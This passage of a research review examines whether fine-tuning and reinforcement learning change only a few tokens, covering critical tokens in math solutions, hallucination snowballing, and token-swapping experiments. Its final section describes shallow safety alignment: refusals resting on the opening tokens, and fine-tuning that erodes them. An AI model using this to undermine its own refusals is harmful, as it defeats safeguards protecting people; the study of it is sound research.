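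| Continuations | 64 per position | One greedy continuation per replacement | 64 per position |
| Frequency | 199 of 200 wrong solutions | Often under 12% of tokens | 709 tokens, in 358 of 1,610 solutions |

A wrong solution ends in a wrong answer, so its chance of success has to reach zero somewhere, even if gradually, and the 199 out of 200 is therefore not evidence of forks. Making the model avoid the critical token is a more informative test. In the main example in *Critical Tokens Matter*, no continuation after the word "owed" is right, but the model is much more likely to succeed with "paid" in its place. Across the 200 solutions, all by the base version of Llama-3-8B, banning the critical token and letting the model choose another gave a correct answer about 30 per cent of the time. Given 64 attempts, the model solved over 90 per cent of the problems. Both figures are zero by definition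 when the critical token is in place, so the gap looks larger than it would in a fair comparison.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Finding the Cracks*, using slightly looser thresholds. They took 100 wrong solutions by the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and compared replacing the critical token with sampling whole new solutions. Replacing the token produced correct answers more often. In one problem, 7,000 of the 10,000 spectators at a match are men, and the rest include five times as many children as women. The model first writes that it will find the number of women, then counts all 3,000 remaining spectators as women and answers 15,000 children. When the researchers replace the token for "women" with "remaining", the model sets up an equation and reaches the correct answer, 2,500. The replaced word comes in the first sentence of the solution, before any arithmetic, where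 it looks like a choice of phrasing.

In the school problems, 45 of 100 critical tokens were numbers or operators such as a plus sign, and only 18 were function words. In the harder problems the figures were 56 and 23. Human annotators marked a different token as the error in 65 per cent of the school problems and 87 per cent of the harder ones. In the school problems, the critical token came after the error about as often as before it, so the model could sometimes still have recovered from a mistake it had just written.

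Ruan and colleagues' definition takes less compute to apply but is harder to interpret. One greedy continuation shows whether a replacement led to a wrong answer, but not how much it changed the chance of a right one. The model's third choice may also make no sense in context, such as a wrong digit in a finished calculation, which would make any original token look indispensable. Because this error overstates how many tokens are indispensable, the negative result is fairly strong. At the great majority of positions, the model could write its second or third choice and still reach the right answer.

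The researchers then trained models on the critical tokens alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over 11 sets of mathematics problems was 48.3 before training, 52.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on every token of the same solutions, and 59.2 after fine-tuning on only the critical ones. Fine-tuning on an equal number of tokens chosen for their high entropy gave 55.4. Critical-token training beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.6 points for OLMo2-7B and by only 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Every token in the training data was already the model's own first choice, so this training mostly raised the probability of tokens the model already preferred, yet it still changed many final answers.

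Ko and colleagues' study of cliff tokens comes closest to measuring one token's effect directly. They estimated the chance of success after every token in solutions by seven tuned models. For the wrong solutions that contained a cliff, they then generated new continuations, either keeping the first cliff token or starting just before it. For Llama-3.1-8B on school problems, 23 per cent of the continuations that kept the token were correct, compared with 60 per cent of those that started before it.

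They also report that with the token removed, the model could solve each of these problems within 64 attempts. The definition almost guarantees this, because a drop of 18 points requires a success rate of at least 18 per cent beforehand, and at that rate 64 failures in a row would happen about three times in a million.

A more serious problem is that about 29 per cent of the cliffs must be sampling noise or some other artefact of the measurement. Ko and colleagues class these cliffs as "deterministic", meaning that the model chose the token with a probability of at least 0.99. The success rate just before a token is an average over everything the model might write next. If the model writes a token with probability 0.99, then 99 in 100 of the continuations sampled just before that token also contain it, so adding it can't lower the true success rate by more than 1 percentage point. Noise on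 this scale is not surprising, because the researchers applied their test at every position, and it flags a cliff by chance at roughly one position in 300 when the true success rate is steady at 50 per cent.

The next table shows the results of the removal test on competition problems (MATH500). It also shows the share of each model's cliffs, across all the problem sets, that fell on near-certain tokens.

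| Model | Wrong solutions tested | Correct with the cliff token | Correct without it | Cliffs on near-certain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | 15% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 27% | 54% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 23% | 43% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 43% | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21 | 31% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 39% | 48% | 45% |

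The Llama models, which have the fewest impossible cliffs, gain most from removing one. This is what we would expect if noise accounts for many of the cliffs in the other models. But noise can't explain the Llama gains, because the researchers drew new samples for this test. In those models, single tokens do lower a solution's chance of success by 20 to 32 points.

Even a genuine cliff doesn't always settle the answer. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4 per cent still reached the correct answer. In one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69 to 34 per cent at one token and later from 44 to 16 per cent at another. It rose to 80 per cent after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

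### When a false claim becomes fixed

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how one hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can lead to another. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is prime. More than 95 per cent of the time, the model's first token was "Yes" or "No", so it answered before writing out any of the steps. The answer was often wrong, and the model then defended it with further false claims. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When asked about such claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

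The models evidently had enough knowledge to reject most of these claims, so a natural explanation is that the answer they had already given led them to make the claims. But the researchers never forced the opposite first word to see whether the model's justification would change too. Within each of the three question sets, every question also had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to answer "No" to hard questions about primes would have made the same errors. Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 10 per cent or less on the primes and to zero on a set about US senators. That supports the idea that answering too early caused the errors, though step-by-step prompting changes the whole response and not just one token.

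In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities as Qwen and Llama models began answering short factual questions. The tuned versions give the answer straight away. In 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers, the model had assigned at least 20 per cent probability to tokens that could begin the right answer, and this share was highest in the largest models.

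This range overstates how often the right answer was within reach. In about four-fifths of these cases, the first token matched the right answer but the rest of the response did not, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured Adam Smith. The clear cases, in which the first token was wrong, make up only 3 to 10 per cent of the tuned models' errors. In one, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint", "St" and "C" a combined probability of about 0.5, but greedy decoding picked "Mos", the most likely single token at 0.31. One token settled the factual claim here, and sampling would have begun correctly about half the time.

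Yeom and colleagues also tested the base versions, which most studies of forks don't do. In the clear cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In the base models it stayed close to 0.30 at every size. Tuning seems to make large models put more probability on a single first word of an answer, whether it is right or wrong. It also makes the answer come earlier, since the base models tended to write some filler first. A count of shifted tokens misses the increase in probability wherever the base model already ranked the wrong token first.

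In longer texts, a model's uncertainty tends to rise at the start of a false passage. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses by Llama-2 and Mistral chat models in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. The model's uncertainty distinguished the first token of such a passage from ordinary text with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For later tokens the score was barely above 0.5. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar jump in entropy, from 1.18 to 1.66, at the start of 1,136 false passages. We would expect this pattern if the first token commits the model and the others follow from it. But neither study resampled from that token, so neither shows that a different choice would have led to a true statement.

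Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong completions. In 23 of the 25 that Akarlar analysed further, the predictions for right and wrong completions separated immediately after the first generated token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two texts that begin with different words will nearly always have different predictions for the next one, whether or not they are true. Akarlar also found that the model's internal state before it had written anything predicted how often each prompt would lead to a falsehood, with a correlation of 0.78. The first token may decide whether a particular completion is right, but the prompt has already determined how likely each outcome is.

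Some errors depend very little on any one token. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that when an open model was asked 210 times whether to walk or drive, 194 responses wrongly chose walking and 10 chose driving. Allowing the model up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning first made almost no difference. Other errors develop gradually. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) followed a model that answers questions about pictures and found that the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8 per cent of its errors, and later in the rest. The token that states a claim may not be the one that determined it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's likely continuations can settle on an answer, right or wrong, before the answer appears in the text, although an early lead can also reverse.

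### Forks in one model and shifts between two

These experiments show that forks exist, but not that the tokens shifted by training fall on them. To find that out, researchers would have to locate the forks in a response and look up the base rank of each one, and none of these studies did both.

Searching for forks only in the tuned model could miss the most important ones. Suppose tuning has raised the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.99. The outcome distribution is then almost the same before and after that word, so change-point detection would find no break, and there would be no cliff. Forking Paths Analysis wouldn't try another opening, because no other has a probability of at least 5 per cent. Yet replacing "Sorry" with "Sure" might still turn a refusal into an answer. The more firmly training has settled a choice, the less it looks like a fork in the tuned model. The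 same search would find this fork in the base model, where both openings still have a reasonable chance. A test like that of Ruan and colleagues would also find it, because it tries the model's second and third choices however unlikely they are.

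## Whether the shifted tokens account for gains in problem solving

Researchers can test whether the shifted tokens affect problem solving without first finding the forks in a solution. They swap tokens between a base model and its tuned version where the two disagree, let the model finish each solution, and count the problems solved correctly. If the shifted tokens affected only wording, the swap would not change the score.

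The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* reports the fullest version of this experiment. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two tuned versions, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL was trained with ordinary GRPO, and DAPO with a variant that lets each update raise a token's probability further and drops the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model was right in 8 per cent of attempts, SimpleRL in about 26 per cent and DAPO in about 45 per cent.

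### How many positions each kind of training changes

The team replayed each tuned model's responses through the base model and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence at every position. It was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. On average the divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end, where the model states its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely, with large divergences scattered throughout.

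Supervised fine-tuning changed the model far more than reinforcement learning did. The team trained the same base model on 42,000 solutions from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The divergence from the base model was larger and stayed high throughout the response, and more of the tuned model's first choices came from outside the base model's top three. The parameters also changed more. The team measured this by dividing the total change in the parameters by their combined size before and after training. With the same amount of data and number of training steps, the result was 0.0014 for reinforcement learning and 0.0035 for supervised fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.0094.

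Much of this difference probably comes from who wrote the training text. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed that, for a given reward, a single token in that text pushes on the model's scores for the next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token. A token with a probability of 0.02 therefore pushes 49 times as hard as one with 0.98. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text, so most of the tokens already had a probability close to 1. In one step of DAPO training, 59 per cent of them had a probability of at least 0.98, and only 3 per cent had one below 0.02. The same formula holds for supervised fine-tuning, but there the text comes from another author and presumably contains many more tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The count of shifted tokens after reinforcement learning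 is low partly because the model trains on its own text, and it would be low even if the few strong pushes mattered a lot.

The shifted tokens do seem to matter. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO while blocking the least likely tokens as it generated its own training text. Even a mild filter, which removed the tokens in roughly the bottom 5 per cent of probability at each position, substantially lowered the trained model's score on AIME 2024.

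### Exchanging tokens in both directions

In the forward test, the base model writes the response and the tuned model steps in wherever the two distributions are far enough apart. With $s_t$ for the prefix at position $t$, the switching rule is

$$x_t \sim \begin{cases} T(\cdot \mid s_t) & \text{if } D_{JS}(T, B) > \varepsilon \\ B(\cdot \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the divergence exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, the tuned model supplies one token, and the base model continues from the new prefix until the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$ again. In the reverse test, the tuned model generates the text and the base model supplies single tokens at the points where the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$.

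The team also capped the number of interventions at $k$, after which the main model finishes alone, even if it reaches positions where the other model would have stepped in. Repeating the test with increasing values of $k$ gives a curve of accuracy against the number of interventions. Each point is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

Many interventions change nothing because the second model picks the same token the first would have written. The table excludes these and gives the average number of tokens per response that had changed by the time accuracy roughly reached the second model's level.

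| Problems | Tuned model | Tokens inserted | Number changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | tuned into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base into tuned | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | tuned into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base into tuned | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
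| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | tuned into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base into tuned | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | tuned into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base into tuned | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | below 4.5% |

Using 38 tokens from SimpleRL triples the base model's number of correct answers on AIME 2024, and inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's output removes the whole gain. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 SimpleRL tokens did slightly better than SimpleRL, but with 30 problems, a lead of one or two points is too small to support a conclusion. The team found the same pattern in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another family.

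### What the exchange guarantees

Part of this result had to happen, for the same reason as the exact match that Akgül and colleagues found. With a threshold of zero, the forward mixture is the tuned model and the reverse mixture is the base model. So accuracy reaching the other model's level after enough exchanges is weak evidence for any conclusion.

At the thresholds that the team really used, the result was likely but not certain. The paper proves a bound for a version of the rule based on KL divergence:

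$$D_{KL}(\text{mixture} \parallel T) \le \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions at which the tuned model does not step in. Take a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions. The bound is then 27, and by Pinsker's inequality any value of 2 or more allows accuracy to change by any amount. The true divergence is much smaller than the bound, since the two models nearly agree at most of those positions, but the team had to find that out by measurement.

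The number of exchanges is informative because a model that had learned to reason differently throughout might disagree with its base version at most positions. But 38 tokens isn't a minimum, since a different rule for choosing positions would give a different number. The team set the threshold separately for each test, from 0.002 for the Mistral model to 0.1 for DAPO on AIME 2025. The count also depends on which model's text is being compared. SimpleRL was used at 7.6 per cent of positions in the forward test on AIME 2024, including those where it changed nothing, although fewer than 2 per cent of positions in its own responses diverge noticeably. One reason may be that the 7.6 per cent is an average over responses, so short ones count as much as long ones.

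The choice of position matters. When the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions as a control, accuracy rose much more slowly for the same number of tokens.

The budget curve is more informative than its endpoint because the procedure doesn't guarantee a gain from a small budget. After the last intervention, the base model chooses every remaining token itself, even where the two models disagree. Accuracy still rose with the first few borrowed tokens and kept rising steadily as the budget grew. The team concludes that the gain builds up over many decisions, but an average over problems can't establish that. If every solution had exactly one decisive token, early in some and late in others, a larger budget would reach it in more of the solutions, and the average would rise just as smoothly. Researchers would have to exchange the tokens one at a time to tell the two cases apart.

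The reverse test is the study's strongest evidence on whether the change is superficial. The tuned model writes 95 per cent of the text, including whatever follows each inserted token, so it has many chances to recover, yet it does no better than the base model. Whatever SimpleRL learned evidently doesn't work independently of these few tokens. However, the random control covers only the forward direction. Perhaps 29 slightly unlikely tokens would spoil a careful solution whichever model they came from. Inserting the tuned model's own second choices at the same positions would settle this.

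### Words that were already on the list

The team also checked how the base model had ranked the tuned models' first-choice tokens at positions with a divergence above 0.1. About 30 per cent were already the base model's first choice, and training had changed only their probability. More than 80 per cent for DAPO, and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL, were in the base model's top three. Training rarely made a very unlikely token the first choice. About 5 per cent of DAPO's first choices at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a base probability below 0.01.

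If the tuned models decoded greedily, fewer than one in five of DAPO's most changed positions, and fewer than one in ten of SimpleRL's, would count as shifted by Lin and colleagues' cut-off. The original way of counting would therefore miss most of the largest changes in a comparison where accuracy rose from 8 to 45 per cent.

The same figures support the view that training selects among existing candidates, although a long chain of likely second choices can still be a very unlikely solution. The team also cautions that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter more than one would expect from their number, since DAPO promoted such tokens more often than SimpleRL and also gained more.

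Most of the base model's tokens in the reverse test were plausible in context, and they often seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. The team infers that a choice between tokens with the same meaning can still change the course of a solution. Resampling had already found individual cases of this, such as the opening bracket in GPT-3.5's solution to a school problem. The reverse test is less conclusive because it measures the joint effect of about 30 replacements. If 25 of them replaced a word with a synonym and five replaced one operation with another, those five could account for the entire effect.

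### Repeating the test on other models

Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Sparse but Critical*, ran the forward test on three pairs of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The base models scored between 3 and 11 per cent on AIME 2024 and the tuned models between 46 and 55. The aim was to find out which rule picks the right positions with the fewest replacements. One rule replaced the base model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high, and another wherever the KL divergence was high. A third looked at the token $y$ that the base model had just sampled and computed

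$$\Delta \log p = \log T(y \mid s_t) - \log B(y \mid s_t)$$

If this was strongly negative, meaning that training had taught the model to avoid that token, the tuned model wrote another in its place.

All three rules brought the base model up to the tuned model's accuracy by replacing between 5 and 30 per cent of tokens. The third rule needed the fewest replacements, around 10 per cent, followed by divergence and then entropy. Random replacement again raised accuracy much more slowly. The order makes sense, because a high divergence marks a position where the models disagree even if the base model picked a good token. It also fits the finding of Akgül and colleagues that learning which tokens to avoid helped about as much as learning which to prefer. Ten per cent of a long solution is still several hundred tokens, so "a few tokens" describes these pairs only loosely.

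In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues also repeated their AIME experiment with three pairs of models on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. They tested a rival explanation, that training only makes a model more inclined to give the responses it already found most likely. To imitate this without training, they used power sampling, which favours the base model's likeliest responses by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

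| Pair | Base model | Base model with power sampling | Base model with tuned tokens at disagreements | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |

Power sampling recovers 18 to 27 per cent of the gain and brings no consistent improvement on AIME. The tuned tokens recover at least 86 per cent in every pair. The particular token choices therefore matter, not just a general increase in confidence.

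The borrowed tokens also make solutions longer. On AIME the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens, the tuned model's 6,504 and the mixture's 6,217, although the tuned model supplied only about 4 per cent of the mixture's tokens. The base model's failures to give an answer explain only a small part of the gap in scores. About 12 per cent of its AIME responses stopped without one. If those responses had been right as often as the others, its score would have risen from 10 to about 11.4 per cent, compared with the mixture's 18.4.

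Some of the gain comes from the opening tokens. In the models Wang and colleagues studied, the base and tuned versions diverged most at the first two tokens. But in Zhang and colleagues' test on AIME, opening with "Alright" recovered only about a third of the gain, and the tuned model's later choices contributed more.

If the later choices were a matter of style, a simple rule should be able to copy that style. Zhang and colleagues tried this with "Wait", which their tuned model writes about 5.7 times per response and their base model about 0.3 times. They forced the base model to write it whenever it began a new section straight after a formula, where the tuned model often writes it. Accuracy on AIME fell from 10 to 4.5 per cent. Forcing the word wherever it was among the base model's top five candidates gave 6.3 per cent, and all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong.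 The word helps only at the right moment, and choosing that moment is part of what the tuned model contributes.

Few of the borrowed tokens are openings, pauses or similar markers. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, under 3 per cent were such markers and 75 per cent were ordinary content words, including many paraphrases. Most of the paraphrases may have contributed nothing to these successes. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by running the mixture without them.

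### A larger model as the guide

In all of these pairs, the tuned model was made by tuning the base model it corrects. Shen and colleagues instead used a much stronger guide. Qwen3-0.6B, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote the solution, and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion, supplied single tokens where the disagreement score was both above a fixed threshold and well above its average over the preceding 64 tokens. The researchers chose both limits using school mathematics problems and kept them for all six test sets.

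Disagreement was highly concentrated, with an average concentration of 0.94 on a scale where 0 means that all tokens contribute equally and 1 means that a single token accounts for everything. The 1 per cent of positions with the most disagreement clustered early, most often about a twentieth of the way into the response. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were right and the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, both averaged over the six test sets.

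| Who writes | Share written by the 8B model | Right per attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 0% | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| 8B model at random positions | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| 8B model at the beginning only | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| 8B model at disagreements | 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| 8B model at disagreements | 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| 8B model where the base model is uncertain | 8% | 65.8 | 87.2 |
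| 0.6B tuned model | 0% | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| 8B tuned model | 100% | 78.1 | 87.3 |

With about 8 per cent of its tokens corrected at points of disagreement, the small base model solved as many problems in eight attempts as the tuned model of its own size. In two good controls, the stronger model supplied a quarter of the text, either at random positions or all at the start, and this helped less than correcting 4 per cent of tokens at points of disagreement. Correcting 13 per cent took 152 of 400 problems from unsolved to solved and only three from solved to unsolved.

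The result for uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the paper's account. Shen and colleagues offer uncertainty as a substitute that takes less compute, since only the base model is needed to determine when to use the other model. Yet it did better with 8 per cent of the tokens than the disagreement score did with 13. They also report that disagreement coincides with the base model's uncertainty, but this is partly because their disagreement score, the cross-entropy, includes the base model's own entropy. Uncertain positions therefore score higher even if the two models agree.

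The main obstacle to reading this as a test of what tuning changes is that the guide is larger than the base model. With 13 per cent of its tokens from the 8B model, the small base model was right 52 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for its tuned version. The guide evidently supplied something that tuning a model of that size doesn't produce. Some of the difference could be knowledge, or arithmetic that the small model can't do, since a borrowed digit can contain the result of a calculation. The success of the uncertainty rule would fit this, because a small model is presumably uncertain wherever it lacks knowledge. Among the pairs of equal size that Huang and colleagues tested, uncertainty was the least efficient of the three rules.

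To remove the difference in size, Shen and colleagues tested a second pair of models. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the guide was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. The base model was right in 4.6 per cent of attempts and the guide in 64.8 per cent. Correcting 3 per cent of the tokens raised the base model's accuracy only to 12.0 per cent. Correcting 12 per cent raised it to 38.0 per cent, and correcting 20 per cent raised it to 55.4. Correcting a minority of tokens still recovered most of the gain, but it took many more tokens than in most of the reinforcement-learning pairs, as one would expect because supervised fine-tuning shifts a larger share of tokens. The guide may also have picked up knowledge from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so matching the models' sizes removes only part of the problem.

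The paper describes the decisive tokens as early and "planning-related". In one example, the small model misreads an ambiguous sentence about a football match, answers 42, then 13.5, and repeats itself endlessly. When the guide inserts words such as "But" and "Wait", the output returns to the sentence and arrives at 16. The overall figures support the paper's description less clearly. Shen and colleagues labelled tokens as planning if they matched a list of keywords including "first", "so", "but", "wait", "if" and "calculate", and as execution if they were numbers, operators, brackets or variables. They excluded all other tokens. Planning words made up 1.9 per cent of the labelled tokens overall and 14.1 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent of disagreements.

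That is about 7.5 times the usual share, but only one labelled token in seven. The rest were numbers and symbols. The proportion varied from 5 per cent on school problems to 29 per cent on AIME 2025. A third of the labelled tokens that the 8B model wrote during its interventions were planning words. A keyword list can overcount or undercount planning, since it includes "so", which often just introduces the next line of a calculation, and omits the name of the quantity to work out next, which can be a real decision. The results support the claim that the guide intervenes unusually often at planning words, but they don't show that planning accounts for most of what it does.

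### Outside mathematics

*Sparse but Critical* exchanged tokens only on mathematics problems, although it found the same sparse pattern of divergence on AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Huang and colleagues tested their replacement rules on AIME 2024, and Zhang and colleagues also used only mathematics problems.

Shen and colleagues tried their method on 50 of the GPQA questions. The small base model was right in 22.5 per cent of attempts, no better than guessing among four options. Taking 5 per cent of its tokens from the 8B model raised its accuracy to 37.1 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for the 8B model alone. That closes a little over a third of the gap, much less than in mathematics. They also report that the guided model solved 88 per cent of the questions within eight attempts, compared with 78 per cent for the 8B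 model. This is weak evidence of problem-solving ability, because eight random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options would include the right answer about 90 per cent of the time.

The tuned version of the 0.6B model was right 23.0 per cent of the time, only half a point more than its base version, so this test can't show whether a few tokens account for the effect of tuning. The gains that *Nudging* found outside mathematics can't show this either, since they came from instruction-following and not from long reasoning. Shen and colleagues leave programming, questions that combine several facts, and tasks for autonomous agents to future work.

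## Whether a refusal decided by its opening words is superficial

Refusals are easier to study than mathematics solutions because there are only two main outcomes, and the first few words usually show which one will follow. The label "stylistic" is also hardest to defend for refusals, since Lin and colleagues apply it to "sorry" and "cannot" as well as to greetings.

The central study is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first released in 2024. They gave Llama-2 and Gemma models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. The tuned models refused in uniform language. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the tuned Gemma-7B wrote "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

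### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

Qi and colleagues then supplied the opening of the base models' responses and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
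| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a fixed opening, the tuned Llama-2 gave no harmful responses and the tuned Gemma gave them 2.1 per cent of the time. Starting the base Llama-2's response with "I cannot" closes 76 per cent of the gap between it and the tuned version, and the longest opening closes 97 per cent. With that longest opening, the base Gemma gives slightly fewer harmful responses than the tuned Gemma does without one. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining rarely goes on to help.

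The worked refusal example assumed that 95 per cent of responses with a refusal opening would end in refusal. Here between 84 and 99 per cent of such responses were harmless, so the assumption was reasonable. But "harmless" is a looser standard than "refused", because a response that wandered off the subject would also count as harmless. The first row includes refusals that the base models began on their own, so the table probably understates the difference between a refusal opening and a compliant one.

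These results fit the view that tuning adds no new ability, since the base models could already complete a refusal, but not the view that the change is superficial. Tuning cut Llama-2's harmful answers from two-thirds of cases to none, and changing the first few words of its answers is enough to produce most of that effect.

### Shallow and superficial

Qi and colleagues measured where in a response the tuned models differ from their base versions. They took harmful answers that another model had written to the same 330 requests and computed the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model at each position. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. The researchers call safety training with this profile "shallow".

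Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline along the tuned model's own responses. Tuning has done little to change how the model would continue a harmful answer, since the tuned and base models agree on the later tokens. A refusal may therefore not be secure, even if the model reliably starts by refusing.

An extreme case from the paper shows how this can happen. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$. The tuned model's probability of writing the whole answer is

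$$T(h \mid x) = T(h_1 \mid x)\; T(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. If tuning reduces the first factor to zero, the model never writes this answer, even if the second factor is still 1. For someone who simply asks, the outcome has changed completely, but the whole change depends on a single token. Refusals that rest on so few tokens have proved easier to undermine than their reliability in ordinary use would suggest.

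The researchers also tested whether limiting changes to the opening of a response preserves refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat to summarise conversations, with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to its predictions for the first five tokens. Afterwards, 3.2 per cent of its responses to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 23.4 per cent after the same training without the penalty, and its summaries were almost as good. Gemma's refusals barely changed with or without the penalty, so models with similar divergence profiles can differ in robustness.

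*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment does not establish that tuning affects only style.

### Why training changes the opening most

Training examples usually contain complete refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, yet their effect is concentrated at the start. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the choice of examples. People who write model responses have no reason to write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised.

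Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation based on how the model learns from each token. Their argument has three steps:

1. Once a response has taken a clear direction, the base model is confident about how it continues. They call this autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the next token of the response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training.
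2. A token that the model already expects has little to teach it, because its push on the model's scores is proportional to $1-p$, the relation that Huang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.
3. The first training step therefore changes mainly the opening. The model remains confident about the later tokens, so the next step has the same imbalance, and so on.

They prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference tuning. They show that when the base model is confident, the sensitivity of its next-token probabilities to changes in its scores is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The proof also requires the total amount of training to be small, because the permitted step size shrinks as the number of steps grows.

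The first step is the one that needs evidence. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far from the near-certainty that the proof assumes. They acknowledge this, but say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible.

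The gap is a serious problem for the argument as stated. Suppose a refusal has five opening tokens, each with probability 0.05, and 200 later ones. The combined push from the opening tokens is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. The later tokens add only 2 if each has probability 0.99, but 100 if each has probability 0.5. In the second case, the bound of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, which is too loose to rule anything out.

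The conclusion could still be right, because pushes in opposite directions cancel. If half of the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "provide", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5, then every example pushes fairly hard but the average push is zero. The pushes cancel as long as the base model's probabilities match how often each word occurs in the training refusals, even if the model is uncertain of the next word. Since base models complete refusals readily, a rough match is plausible, though the average probabilities that Lyu and colleagues report can't show how close it is.

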